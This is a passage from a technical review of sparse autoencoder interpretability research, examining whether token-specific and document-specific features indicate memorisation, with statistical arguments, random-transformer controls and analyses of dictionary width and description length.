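Consider a feature that fires once per million tokens on average. In a sample of 524,288 tokens, the size that Cho and colleagues used for their ablations, it should fire about 0.52 times. If firings are independent, there is a 59% chance that it never fires, a 31% chance that it fires once and a 10% chance that it fires more often. Among features of this kind that appear in the sample at all, about three-quarters therefore appear exactly once, and each of them will seem to fire on only one document. Yet over a training set of 300 billion tokens, such a feature would fire about 300,000 times. (Cho and colleagues left out features with fewer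 than five active positions, so their ablations mostly avoid this problem.)

Neuronpedia's pages for GPT-2 small use a larger sample of 24,576 passages with 128 tokens each, or about 3.1 million tokens. The same feature would fire there about three times, too few even for the purity measure, which needs 20. Some pages list no activations. Those features may never fire, or they may fire too rarely to appear in the sample.

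A very rare feature can have a general meaning. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) describes a feature that fired on 159 of 500,000 data points. Its explanation, that one side of the diaphragm sits too high, was among the most accurate in the study. In a sample of 3,000 data points, the feature would have fired about once, and a researcher could easily have mistaken it for a memory of one patient.

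### What a claim about one document needs

The most obvious requirement for identifying these features is a large corpus. If a feature never fires in $n$ tokens of other text, its true rate there could still be about $3/n$, at 95% confidence. For 524,288 tokens, this upper limit is 5.7 firings per million tokens, or 1.7 million firings in a training set of 300 billion tokens. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) measured how often features fire over 100 million tokens of web text. A feature that never fired in a sample of that size could still fire about 9,000 times in the training set. A scan can therefore put an upper limit on how often a feature fires elsewhere, but it can't practically show that the feature fires on only one document.

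Researchers usually guard against small samples by ignoring features that fire too rarely. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026), for instance, drew most of its features from those that fired at least 20 times in 16 million tokens of held-out text. This is sensible for most purposes, but it would exclude nearly every example-specific feature, since a feature for one training document should not fire on held-out text. Researchers need the training documents to find such features and a large held-out sample to test whether they fire elsewhere.

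Researchers also have to remove duplicates before counting the documents on which a feature fires. Copies of a software licence on a thousand web pages would make a feature specific to that text appear to fire on a thousand different documents. Duplicates can also make a string-specific feature look token-specific. If a feature fires only on the word "provided" in that licence, its top 20 activations may all be on "provided", which gives it a purity of 1. Near-copies that differ only in a name or date cause the same errors, so they have to be removed too.

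The count should cover every activation, including weak ones. A long article about an obscure town may mention the town 20 times and fill the list of top activations, hiding weaker activations on other towns. The entropy measure can detect this if $p_t$ is the share of firings in each document instead of on each token. Automatic labels are less helpful. For example, the labelling instructions in *Beyond Token Scale* rule out "one-document coherence" as an explanation for a feature, so an example-specific feature could never receive that label.

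Finally, the document must have been in the model's training data for the model to have memorised it. This is difficult to check for GPT-2 because OpenAI never released its training set. Neuronpedia's examples for GPT-2 small come from OpenWebText, an outside reconstruction of that set that may not contain the same pages. The SAEs were also trained on OpenWebText, so a feature specific to one of its documents may come from the SAE's training rather than GPT-2's. Pythia's training data is public, so researchers can look for features specific to documents that were in Pythia's training data but not in the SAE's.

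## Why common tokens get their own features without memorisation

An SAE's training text can also explain many of its token-specific features. Dooms and Wilhelm argue that an SAE gives common tokens their own features because this is an easy way to reduce its error, whether or not the model has memorised anything. They base this on the observations that short sequences of tokens recur far more often than any particular wider context, and that the activation at a position stays close to what the token there would produce alone.

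### How frequency shapes the dictionary

An n-gram is a run of *n* consecutive tokens. Dooms and Wilhelm count about 2,000 n-grams in OpenWebText that occur more than a million times as often as an arbitrary one, whereas a particular paragraph usually occurs once. An SAE therefore has many training examples of how the model represents " the" or " of the", and few of how it represents any specific longer passage.

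To test the second observation, they ran several language models on about 38,000 prompts of 128 tokens each. They compared the activation at the end of each prompt with the activations that single tokens produce when preceded only by the start-of-sequence marker. In every layer of every model, the closest match was the prompt's last token, or a variant with different spacing or capitals, more than 20% of the time. For most of these models, a random guess would be right about one time in 50,000. In GPT-2 small, the last three tokens were generally enough to approximate the full activation.

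These similarities are in direction only, and Dooms and Wilhelm point out that the approximations don't preserve the quality of the model's predictions. The wider context may therefore make up a small part of the activation but have a large effect on the predictions. An SAE's loss measures only the size of the missing part.

A simplified calculation shows why this favours token-specific features. Write the activation as $x = u_t + v_c$, where $u_t$ is the part due to the current token $t$ and $v_c$ is the part due to the context $c$, at right angles to it. Let $p_t$ be the share of positions that hold the token and $q_c$ the share that fall in the context. If the dictionary covers neither part yet, a feature for one of them can reduce the average squared error by at most

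$$p_t \lVert u_t \rVert^2 \quad \text{(token)} \qquad \text{or} \qquad q_c \lVert v_c \rVert^2 \quad \text{(context)}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that " the" fills 5% of positions and adds a component of squared length 4 to the activation at each one, while physics passages fill 0.1% of positions and add a component of squared length 1. A feature for " the" then reduces the SAE's average squared reconstruction error by 0.2, which is 200 times the 0.001 reduction from a feature for physics.

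A dedicated feature also improves sparsity, because one active feature can replace several shared ones. If this account is right, common tokens should have lower reconstruction error and fewer active features than rare ones.

### Evidence from GPT-2 small

Both predictions held in the public SAEs for GPT-2 small. In layers 5, 8 and 11, the error on single tokens fell as their frequency in OpenWebText rose, and common tokens also activated fewer features. The error on pairs of tokens fell less steeply, possibly because common pairs consist of common tokens that the SAE already reconstructs well. The most common tokens tended to have their own feature, while less common ones shared a feature with tokens of similar meaning.

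Dooms and Wilhelm then measured how many features respond to at least one token presented alone. In layer 8, 76% did. This figure is less impressive than it looks, because each feature had about 50,000 chances to respond and some responses may have been weak. A better test is whether the tokens that activate a feature on their own predict what it fires on in longer text. The token with the strongest activation did so for 39% of the responding features, and at least one activating token did so for 66%. These are about 30% and 50% of all features in the layer.

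The remaining 24% responded to no single token. The researchers also tried the 212,000 most common n-grams of up to six tokens, and a minority of the layer's features responded to none of them. Their forum post about the method gives 24% as the share that respond to no short n-gram, but the paper gives that figure for single tokens, which fits the 76%. The features that did not respond seemed to have more interesting meanings, and Dooms and Wilhelm suggest that some depend on information from much earlier in the text.

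They also labelled the first 21 features of this SAE by hand. Nine fired on a single token, such as "told", "recipe" or "Pier", and four more fired on a small set of tokens, such as "weeks", "months" and "years". This seems to conflict with the results of Cho and colleagues, who found at most four token-specific features in any layer of GPT-2 small after the second. The two groups are probably using different definitions, since a feature that fires about equally strongly on every "told" can fail Cho and colleagues' gap-ratio test.

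Frequency could explain a feature for "Pier" even though the word isn't especially common. This SAE has 24,576 features for a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so it has room for many words of middling frequency.

Dooms and Wilhelm estimate that 35% to 45% of features mainly reconstruct common single tokens and that almost 70% reconstruct common pairs, with some features in both groups. The correlations with frequency don't prove that the SAE is responsible. Tokens that are common in OpenWebText were presumably common in GPT-2's training data too, so GPT-2 itself may represent them more cleanly.

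### Moving tokens into a table

If an SAE spends features on common tokens only to reduce its error, it should stop doing so once it has another way to reconstruct them. Dooms and Wilhelm tested this with a tokenized SAE, which adds one vector $m_t$ for each vocabulary item to the decoder:

$$\hat{x} = b_d + m_t + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

The encoder doesn't change and still receives the whole activation. When the current token is " river", the decoder automatically adds the table's vector for " river", which doesn't count towards L0. The features only have to represent the rest of the activation, such as the information that the passage is about pollution.

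The researchers start each vector at half the activation that its token produces alone, and halve the encoder's starting weights to match. Training then adjusts both. The table needs a much higher learning rate than the rest of the SAE, up to 100 times as high, because each vector changes only when its token appears.

In layer 8 of GPT-2 small, tokenized SAEs reached the same reconstruction quality as ordinary ones with about 25% fewer active features. Across the layers tested, they matched the final error of an ordinary TopK SAE 6 to 10 times sooner, although the table made each training step 3–5% slower. Replacing the real activations with an SAE's reconstruction raises the model's prediction loss. In Pythia 1.4B, the table reduced this rise from 7.6% to 4.5% in layer 12, from 8.1% to 5.5% in layer 16 and from 15.5% to 12.1% in layer 20. The researchers trained these SAEs on only 70 million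 tokens, so the gains could differ after longer training.

With the table, fewer than 5% of the features responded strongly to any single token on its own. In a blind comparison, the researchers scored 20 features from each SAE for complexity, from 1 for single tokens to 5 for deep meaning. Adding the table raised the average score from 1.7 to 3.0 for TopK SAEs and from 1.1 to 2.9 for standard SAEs. The new features included one for movie storylines, one for the colon in a time of day and one that fires only when the current token has appeared earlier in the prompt. Twenty features is a small sample, as the researchers warn. Between 10% and 50% of the features in these SAEs also never fired.

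Readers of the forum post asked whether the comparison was fair, since the table adds about 50,000 vectors to a dictionary of about 12,000 features. One suggested comparing the tokenized SAE with an ordinary SAE of the same total size. Dooms and Wilhelm partly answered this by reporting that a tokenized SAE eight times as wide as the activation had a lower error than an ordinary SAE 64 times as wide. But the ordinary SAE had trained on only 130 million tokens and was still improving slightly faster than the tokenized one, so the table's advantage at equal size remains uncertain.

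In the discussion, a commenter argued that the meaning of each vector in the table is already known, because a later part of the model that reads from one token's vector receives only the information that this token is present. The commenter added that if the vectors for all number tokens pointed the same way, a component that reads from the vector for " 9" would be detecting numbers in general. Dooms and Wilhelm replied that similar tokens do have similar vectors, with a median cosine of 0.89 between a vector and its closest neighbour in the table. So although the table has a separate entry for each token, much of what it stores is common to several tokens. Token-specific features can be similarly misleading, because separate features may write in nearly the same direction and later layers may respond to them in the same way.

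Two further results from the discussion show that the model's activations contain the current token. Dooms and Wilhelm took activations from the ends of 128-token prompts and looked for the closest vector in the trained table. This identified the exact last token 98% of the time in layer 5 and 88% of the time in layer 10. They had also tried removing the token directions from the activation before encoding it. A feature for "Golden Gate Bridge" normally fires on each of the three words, given the words before it, but without the token directions such features tended not to fire. So features with a wider meaning can also depend on token identity. Dooms and Wilhelm's account allows token-specific features to be real. It attributes their number to how often tokens occur and how much of the activation they explain, neither of which indicates that the model looks anything up.

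### Transformers with random weights

A stronger test is to train SAEs on a model that can't have memorised anything. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did this with Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with three randomised versions and a control:

| Version | Embeddings | Other weights | Same vector for a token each time? |
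|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained | Yes |
| Step 0 | Initial values, before any training | Initial values, before any training | Yes |
| Randomised, including embeddings | Random | Random | Yes |
| Randomised, excluding embeddings | Trained | Random | Yes |
| Control | New random vector at each occurrence | Trained | No |

For the two randomised versions, they replaced each trained weight matrix with weights drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance. This keeps the overall scale of the weights but destroys what the model had learned. They trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream using 100 million tokens of web text. Each SAE had 64 times as many features as the activation has dimensions, with 32 features active per token.

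To score the features, the researchers gave a language model each feature's strongest examples and prompted it to write an explanation. They then gave the same model passages with certain tokens marked and had it judge, from the explanation alone, whether the feature fired on those tokens. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

In Pythia 6.9B, the trained and randomised versions had overlapping scores, while the control stayed close to chance. At the smallest sizes, random models scored lower than trained ones. This agrees with an earlier result by Bricken and colleagues, who could tell a trained one-layer model from a random one by such scores. Heap and colleagues found much the same pattern in Pythia 70M and 410M when they trained the SAEs on a billion tokens, so too little SAE training does not fully explain the similarity in larger models.

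The random models' features are easy to explain because many of them fire on one token, whatever it means in context. In the step 0 model, a layer 12 feature fired on "trainers" at a tennis club, on "task trainers" used in medical simulation and on Asics trainers, the shoes. In a model with all its weights and embeddings randomised, a layer 20 feature fired on "Stark" in the town of Starkville, the company Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark.

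Heap and colleagues measured how closely features were tied to particular tokens by applying Gerasimov and colleagues' entropy formula to each feature's strongest examples. They defined $p_t$ as the share of total activation on token $t$ instead of the share of firings. Lower entropy again means that a feature is tied to fewer tokens. In trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer. In random models, it tended to be lower and didn't rise. The control had consistently high entropy because its tokens had no fixed vectors for features to respond to.

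The control shows what produces these features. The trained weights alone don't yield explainable features if tokens have no consistent vectors, whereas consistent vectors do yield them even if the weights are random. Heap and colleagues suggest one reason. Suppose the activation entering a layer is a sum of a few directions, $x = Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are the directions and most entries of $z$ are zero. A weight matrix $W$ turns this into

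$$Wx = (WD)\,z$$

The directions are the columns of $WD$, but $z$, the list of which directions are present, is unchanged. An SAE trained on $Wx$ can therefore recover structure that was already in the input. In a language model, the simplest such structure is which token is present. Real layers are more complicated than a single matrix, and the researchers' toy experiments suggest that random layers may also add some sparse structure. They left open which effect matters more.

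These results undermine the inference from token-specific features to memorisation. Lookup can't explain these features in a random model, so it isn't needed to explain them in a trained one. If memorisation were their main source, trained models should have more of them than random models, but the entropies suggest they have fewer, at least in later layers. In the earlier formula, $P(N \mid \text{not } H)$ can be high, which brings the likelihood ratio close to 1.

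Despite this result, trained models may have features of their own. Heap and colleagues found some features in trained models that fired on many different tokens and still had accurate explanations. In random models, features that fired on more tokens generally had worse explanations. Heap and colleagues say explicitly that SAEs may capture information from trained models that random ones lack, and that their criticism is of average scores. An average could also hide a few token-specific features that do take part in a lookup. A trained model may have a feature for "river" that looks just like one in a random model, and its later layers may still use that direction to retrieve facts about rivers. The control can't rule this out, because a random model has no facts to retrieve.

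The control also provides little evidence about longer strings and whole documents. The entropy measure covers individual tokens, so it doesn't show how often an SAE on a random model would find a feature for a single licence or article.

### Partly random autoencoders

Another way to test what SAE features reveal is to keep the trained model and make the SAE partly random. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) did this after testing SAEs on artificial data with a known right answer.

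They built vectors of 100 numbers from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time. In the more realistic of two settings, the most common directions were active about 20,000 times as often as the rarest. They then trained four types of SAE with the correct width and L0. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the directions, almost all among the most common. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

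This is the frequency effect that Dooms and Wilhelm described, but in data that contains no language. The figures are consistent with the SAEs finding the most common directions first. A few directions are active so much more often than the rest that the top 7–9% would account for 50–59% of all activity in this setting. An SAE can therefore score well while missing nearly all the rare directions, where a memorised passage would be. Frequency isn't the only problem, because when all directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them but a BatchTopK SAE (which applies the limit on active features to a whole batch of tokens at once) recovered only three of the 3,200.

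For the real model, Korznikov and colleagues used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and SAEs with 73,728 features, trained on 500 million tokens. They compared fully trained SAEs with three restricted ones. In the first, the decoder vectors stayed fixed at their random starting values. In the second, the encoder patterns stayed fixed at theirs, so training could only set each feature's threshold and decoder vector. In the third, called soft-frozen, each decoder vector could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value.

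The soft-frozen SAEs performed nearly as well as the fully trained ones. For one SAE type, they explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for the fully trained version. For another, their explanation score was 0.88, compared with 0.90. They matched or beat the fully trained SAEs on a test of whether changing features can edit one fact about a city without disturbing others. The two SAEs with fully frozen parts were clearly worse at reconstruction, explaining only 58% and 60% of the variance. They came closer to the fully trained SAE on a test of how well a single feature can identify a concept such as sentiment. The SAE with a frozen decoder matched its 70% accuracy, and the one with a frozen encoder reached 65%. Korznikov and colleagues attribute these results partly to chance, since some of the tens of thousands of features will happen to correlate with any given concept.

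The soft-frozen result is less surprising than it first appears. A cosine of 0.8 allows an angle of about 37 degrees. If $d_0$ is the starting vector and $e$ is any direction at right angles to it, training can reach

$$d = 0.8\,d_0 + 0.6\,e$$

The finished decoder vector can then have a cosine of 0.6 with almost any direction, because in a space of 2,304 dimensions nearly every direction is almost perpendicular to $d_0$. For comparison, the token-specific features that Cho and colleagues found in GPT-2 small had an average cosine of 0.67 with their token's embedding. The soft-frozen SAE's encoder was also fully trainable, so it could learn exactly when each feature fires. The SAE therefore had ample freedom to learn token-specific features.

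The frozen encoder is a purer test, and about 30% of its features still had explanation scores above 0.7. Korznikov and colleagues didn't measure how many of these were token-specific, but it would make sense if many were. If activations with the same last token lie close together, a random pattern with a high threshold will tend to fire on whichever tokens are nearest to it. Such a feature would be easy to describe even though neither the model nor the SAE had learned its pattern. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs in general.

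### Designs that reduce token-specific features

If the training objective produces many of the token-specific features, a different objective should produce fewer of them from the same model. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) adds a reward to the objective for features that stay active from one token to the next. This favours features for topics, which usually last for many tokens, over features for a single word such as "told".

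Their design sets aside 20% of the features as high-level ones. Let $z_t$ be the list of values of these features at position $t$, and let $s$ be the cosine similarity between two such lists. Training uses batches of $N$ pairs of neighbouring tokens. For pair $i$, the main part of the added loss is

$$-\log \frac{\exp s\big(z_t^{(i)}, z_{t-1}^{(i)}\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp s\big(z_t^{(i)}, z_{t-1}^{(j)}\big)}$$

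This loss is small when a token's high-level features resemble those of the token before it more than those of tokens from other pairs. Suppose a batch has three pairs. If the similarity is 0.9 with the token before it and 0.1 with the tokens from the other two pairs, the loss is 0.64. If the similarity is 0.1 with all three, as it might be for features that change with every word, the loss is 1.10. The comparison with other pairs prevents the SAE from keeping the same features on all the time.

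The other 80% of the features have no such term and reconstruct what the high-level features leave out. Bhalla and colleagues trained these SAEs on Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B and measured how sharply each feature changes between neighbouring tokens, relative to the change in the model's activation. On Gemma, the average was 0.10 for the high-level features and 0.15 for the rest. A Matryoshka SAE, which also has a first group of features that must reconstruct the activation by themselves, averaged 0.15 for that group and 0.12 for the rest. The temporal SAE explained 75% of the variance, the same as the Matryoshka SAE and one percentage point less than a BatchTopK SAE.

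However, the average over all features hardly changed. It was 0.13 for both the temporal SAE and BatchTopK, and 0.14 for the Matryoshka SAE. The new loss seems to have sorted the features into two groups more than it removed the token-specific ones. The high-level features made it easier to predict the subject of a question from the SAE's output, while information about parts of speech stayed about as easy to recover. The high-level features were also better for steering the model's output, where ordinary features often made the model repeat a token when the researchers turned them up too far.

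Chunk-level SAEs go further and stop reconstructing single positions. *Beyond Token Scale* trained its Mean-Chunk SAE on the average activation over a span of 32 to 512 tokens. In the simplified notation used above, the average over $L$ tokens in one context is

$$\mu = v_c + \frac{1}{L}\sum_{k=1}^{L} u_{t_k}$$

The context part stays at full strength, while the token parts partly cancel. If the token parts varied independently from position to position, the variance they contribute would fall by a factor of $L$. With 128 tokens, token parts that began with four times the context part's variance would end with 1/32 of the context part's variance. Real text repeats words, so the actual reduction is smaller, but it still removes much of the advantage that common tokens have in an ordinary SAE.

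The researchers tested this on Qwen3.5-9B-Base, using the same training text and dictionary width (65,536) for every SAE. A language model judged 1,000 random features from each. A feature counted as high-level if at least six of ten strong examples shared a meaning or function that no simple rule about wording could explain. Mean-Chunk, which uses averaging, had 34.8% high-level features, compared with 17.2% for BatchTopK and 16.8% for the temporal SAE. The temporal SAE's result supports the idea that its loss mainly rearranges features.

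The difference was larger when the researchers rewrote passages in which a writer abandons one plan and tries another, to remove cues such as "wait". Mean-Chunk still detected 66% of these passages, while BatchTopK and the temporal SAE each detected fewer than 5%. A second version, Cross-Chunk, predicts the average activation of a neighbouring passage instead of reconstructing its own. It was the best at matching two passages from the same document that shared few words. The right passage was among its top five candidates 77.0% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the temporal SAE.

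The share of narrow features therefore depends heavily on what the SAE has to reconstruct, even when the model and the text stay the same. But a lack of token-specific features isn't evidence that the model uses rules. If the model looks up "children" at the one position where it reads "child", averaging over 128 tokens would hide that lookup along with the features that only reflect word frequency.

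## How dictionary width splits and merges features

Dictionary width also affects how narrow an SAE's features are. Bricken and colleagues trained a series of SAEs on their one-layer model with the same sparsity penalty but increasing widths, beginning with 512, 4,096 and 16,384 features. As the dictionary grew, broad features split into several narrower ones.

One example involves base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. The narrowest dictionary had a single feature that seemed to fire on all base64 text. The next had three, one that fired mainly on letters, one mainly on digits, and one on base64 that decodes to ordinary text. The third dictionary had many more. The split into three reflected a real difference in the model's predictions, because the digit feature made a further digit much less likely than the other two did. The tokenizer joins neighbouring digits into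 one token, so another digit rarely follows a lone one.

### The feature for " P"

Bricken and colleagues also found many features in narrow dictionaries that fired strongly on a single token, apparently every time it occurred. One fired on " P", the first token of words such as " Pattern", which the tokenizer splits into " P" and "attern". This feature looks like a table entry that lists the likely continuations of " P".

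The researchers found it odd that the narrow dictionary had a single feature for " P". A one-layer model has a direct path from each token to the output that bypasses the MLP, and this path can learn which tokens usually follow " P", so the model didn't need MLP neurons for that. When the researchers searched wider dictionaries by hand, they found many features for " P", each firing in a different context and affecting the predictions differently. They concluded that the model had learned many features for " P", and that the narrow dictionary had merged them because it had no room to represent each one.

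The observations also fit another explanation. The model may store " P" and the context as two separate directions, which a wide SAE could still combine into features for " P" in particular contexts. The narrow dictionary would then be closer to the model. The different effects on predictions don't show which explanation is right, because a combined feature would also write the context's direction, and that would change the predictions. The argument about wasted neurons doesn't show it either, because Heap and colleagues' random transformers show that token identity carries over into later activations even when the model has learned no use for it.

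Widening an SAE's dictionary can split a common token's feature by context and also give separate features to rarer tokens that used to share one. The " P" case is therefore consistent with Cho and colleagues' finding that wider dictionaries have more token-specific features.

### Two explanations for the many "the" features

One of the wider dictionaries had over a hundred features that responded mainly to "the" in different contexts. In the narrowest dictionary, a feature for "the" in mathematical text raised the probability of general words such as "denominator" and "theorem". In the dictionary with 16,384 features, a feature for "the" in machine learning text raised the probability of "dataset" and "classifier" instead. As the dictionaries got wider, some features split and then merged with parts of others, so the features didn't form a simple tree.

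*Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) describes two ways to store such combinations, using an older example of coloured shapes. A local code has one unit for each combination, such as "red circle". A compositional code has separate units for "red" and "circle" and activates both. A feature for "the" in physics belongs to a local code. Local codes resemble memorised lookup because what a later layer learns about red circles doesn't carry over to red squares, whereas in a compositional code, what it learns about "red" applies to every red shape, including shapes that never appeared in red during training.

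Bricken and colleagues considered two explanations for the "the" features. The model might use a compositional code, which the SAE's sparsity penalty turns into a local one, or the model itself might use a local code. They thought the second explanation was likely true to some extent, because a local code allows sharper predictions.

In a one-layer model, each active feature adds a roughly fixed amount to the score of every possible next token. If "the" and "physics" are separate features, the score of a next token $w$ is

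$$s(w) = a_{\text{the}}(w) + b_{\text{physics}}(w)$$

and its probability is proportional to $e^{s(w)}$. Changing the context from mathematics to physics then multiplies the odds of "Lagrangian" against "number" by the same factor after "the" as after "a". If the correct factor were 100 after "the" and 10 after "a", no choice of scores could fit both. Features for each combination could.

This shows how a local code could help the model, but not that the model has one. The model could instead keep separate features and add corrections for the few combinations that need them. The argument is also weaker for deeper models, where later layers could combine the two directions before making a prediction. Limited space is a weak objection to a local code, however, because each position has only one combination of token and context, and superposition works well for features that never occur together.

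A direct test would compare how changing the context shifts the average activation for different tokens. Under a compositional code, the shift should be the same vector for "the" as for "a". If the shifts differ greatly from token to token, the model treats at least some combinations of token and context individually. Training a linear classifier to detect "physics" in the activations isn't enough because, as Olah notes, such a classifier can detect "red" in a local code that has no unit for red.

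### Counting the cost of the dictionary

The sparsity penalty favours a combined feature for "the" in physics text even if the model stores the two parts separately, and the same can happen across a whole vocabulary. Suppose the model has 1,000 token directions and 50 context directions, all at right angles, and each position activates one of each with strength 1. An SAE can use 1,050 separate features, with two active at each position, or 50,000 combined features, with one active. Both reconstruct the activations perfectly, but the combined features have a lower penalty, $1.41\lambda$ instead of $2\lambda$, so a wide enough SAE should learn all 50,000.

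The penalty ignores the size of the dictionary. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, proposed a criterion that can take it into account, called description length. This is the number of bits needed to send the activations to someone else by means of the SAE. The sender transmits the decoder once and then, for each token, the active features and their values. With a dictionary of width $D$ and $B$ bits for each value, the cost per token is at most about

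$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

since naming one of $D$ features takes $\log_2 D$ bits. For an SAE on GPT-2 small with 25,000 features, an L0 of 65 and 7 bits per value, this gives 1,405 bits. Sending the 768 numbers of the activation directly would take 5,376 bits, although the comparison is slightly unfair because the SAE explains only 93% of the variance.

The table applies the same formula to the example, again with 7 bits per number and activations of 768 numbers.

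| | Separate features | Features for combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary width | 1,050 | 50,000 |
| Active features per token | 2 | 1 |
| Sparsity penalty | $2\lambda$ | $1.41\lambda$ |
| Bits per token | 34.1 | 22.6 |
| Bits for the decoder, sent once | 5.6 million | 269 million |

The combinations save 11.5 bits per token, but their decoder takes 263 million more bits, so the separate features give a shorter total description for up to about 23 million tokens of text. The formula also overstates how many bits the separate features need. If the receiver knows that each position has exactly one token and one context, naming both takes $\log_2 1{,}000 + \log_2 50 = 15.6$ bits, the same as naming one of 50,000 combinations. If the features' values also never vary, the sender can leave them out, and the separate features give the shorter description for any amount of text.

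Ayonrinde and colleagues worked through a smaller case with two on/off properties, A and B. An SAE can have one feature for each, or it can have three features that never fire together, for A alone, B alone and both. The three-feature version always has a lower L0, because one feature replaces two whenever A and B occur together. Its description can still be longer. A feature that fires with probability $p$ costs

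$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits per token. Suppose A and B are each present 10% of the time. If they are independent, they occur together 1% of the time, and two features cost 0.94 bits while three cost 0.95. If they occur together 8% of the time, two features still cost 0.94 bits but three cost only 0.69. Splitting is therefore worthwhile, by this criterion, when the properties are strongly correlated. "The" appears in every kind of text, so it probably doesn't need a separate feature for physics. A technical term found almost only in physics might well justify a joint feature.

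Bricken and colleagues had also tried to choose between SAEs by their total information, but that measure didn't generally match how interpretable or sparse the features were. An SAE with hundreds of active features per token could score better than a sparser one because it reconstructed the activations more accurately. Ayonrinde and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing only SAEs with the same reconstruction error, but they tested the selection method on images of handwritten digits, not on a language model.

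### One feature for every data point

As the dictionary widens, the SAE can keep replacing separate features with features for combinations until each activation in the training sample has its own feature. Each decoder vector then points in the direction of one activation, so a single active feature reconstructs that activation perfectly. This also gives the lowest penalty possible for perfect reconstruction. Decoder vectors have length one, so the values of the active features must add up to at least the length of the activation, and one aligned feature achieves this minimum. Such an SAE is a lookup table whatever the model does. If it were trained on a network that adds by rule, it would still have a separate feature for every sum in the sample.

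Ayonrinde and colleagues use description length to argue against the extreme case of a dictionary with one feature for every possible sequence of 128 GPT-2 tokens. They report 13,993 bits per token, but this figure seems to be wrong because it multiplies the two terms in the formula instead of adding them. Adding them gives about 2,006 bits, which is still more than the 1,405 for the ordinary SAE but less than the 5,376 for the raw activation.

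A real lookup dictionary would also need entries only for the activations in the sample. For 300 million activations, identifying an entry and giving its value would take about 35 bits, far fewer than the ordinary SAE needs. The argument against lookup then depends entirely on the bits needed to send the dictionary. Each entry is a copy of an activation and takes another 5,376 bits, so the lookup table compresses nothing.

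The digit images show a milder version of the same effect. Ayonrinde and colleagues trained SAEs of different widths on the images and compared those with equal reconstruction error. The narrow SAEs learned small fragments of digits, while the wide, very sparse ones learned features that looked like whole digits from the dataset. The SAE with the shortest description learned pen strokes that many digits share. No language model was involved, so the features that resembled training examples came entirely from the SAE.

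Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, proved that, for a loss with an L1 penalty, one feature per data point is an optimal solution when width is unlimited. A narrower dictionary can do equally well if many data points lie in the same direction from the SAE's fixed bias, because they can share a feature. The penalty also sets a point at which adding features stops helping. Suppose $r$ is the part of one activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. A new feature that points along $r$ and has a small value $s$ changes the loss on that activation from $\lVert r \rVert^2$ to

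$$(\lVert r \rVert - s)^2 + \lambda s$$

which is lower whenever $\lVert r \rVert > \lambda/2$. In the example with 1,050 separate features, the penalty makes each active feature fall short of its true strength by $\lambda/2$. The two errors are at right angles, so $r$ has length $1.41 \times \lambda/2$, and a feature for the combination reduces the loss.

Under the loss that Dorrell studied, dictionary learning with unlimited width returns the directions in which the data points lie. These directions match the model's own features only if the model rarely combines features. This result weakens Bricken and colleagues' conjecture that unlimited width would return an ideal set of "true features", which narrower dictionaries summarise.

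Shi and colleagues describe an even simpler case, from Makelov and colleagues, in which the data form two round clusters in 100 dimensions. A dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed features had a lower loss than the best two-feature dictionary at every penalty strength up to about 7. Splitting can therefore reduce the loss even when the data have no finer structure.

### Why a general feature and a special case can't coexist

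It seems natural that a wide dictionary could keep a general feature for "the" and add one for "the" in physics. Dorrell showed that an optimal dictionary can't do this. Let $f_1$ and $f_2$ be the values of two features, $m_2$ the average of $f_2$ over all the data, and $\theta$ the angle between their decoder vectors. If feature 2 is sometimes off, one of Dorrell's conditions requires

$$\min_{f_1=0}\frac{f_2}{m_2} - 1 \;\le\; -\cos\theta \;\le\; \max_{f_1=0}\frac{f_2}{m_2} - 1$$

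where the minimum and maximum cover only the tokens on which feature 1 is off.

Two rare, independent features pass the test whatever the angle between their decoder vectors. While feature 1 is off, feature 2 is sometimes zero and sometimes more than twice its average, so the limits are −1 or lower on one side and 1 or higher on the other. The result is different if feature 1 is "the" in general and feature 2 is "the" in physics. Feature 2 is then off whenever feature 1 is off, so both limits are −1. The cosine must therefore be 1, so the two decoder vectors are identical. The dictionary can avoid this by replacing the general feature with several that never fire together, or by keeping the general feature off in physics text, which is called feature absorption. The lack of a general "the" feature in a wide dictionary is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks one.

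Dorrell checked the condition on an SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 small. None of the about 14 million pairs formed by 3,700 features violated it on OpenWebText, the SAE's training text, but some did on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. For instance, a feature for French loan words was always active on French Wikipedia when a grammatical feature was. The relationships between features therefore depend on the text, even within one SAE. The test covered only features that fire fairly often, so it probably left out any specific to one document. The theory also describes an ideal dictionary, which a real SAE may not achieve because its encoder is limited.

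### Whether any width is the right one

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) tested whether SAEs find a unique and complete set of features that can't be divided further. It used eight SAEs for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with widths from 768 to 98,304, and two GemmaScope SAEs.

SAE stitching adds features from a wider SAE to a narrower one. If adding a feature reduces the reconstruction error, the feature carries information that the narrower SAE lacked and counts as novel. If the error rises, the feature duplicates information already there, and it can replace its closest counterparts in the narrower SAE instead. Testing every combination would take too long, so the researchers classified features by the similarity of their decoder vectors. For GPT-2 small, they treated a feature as novel if its cosine similarity with every feature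 in the narrower SAE was below 0.7.

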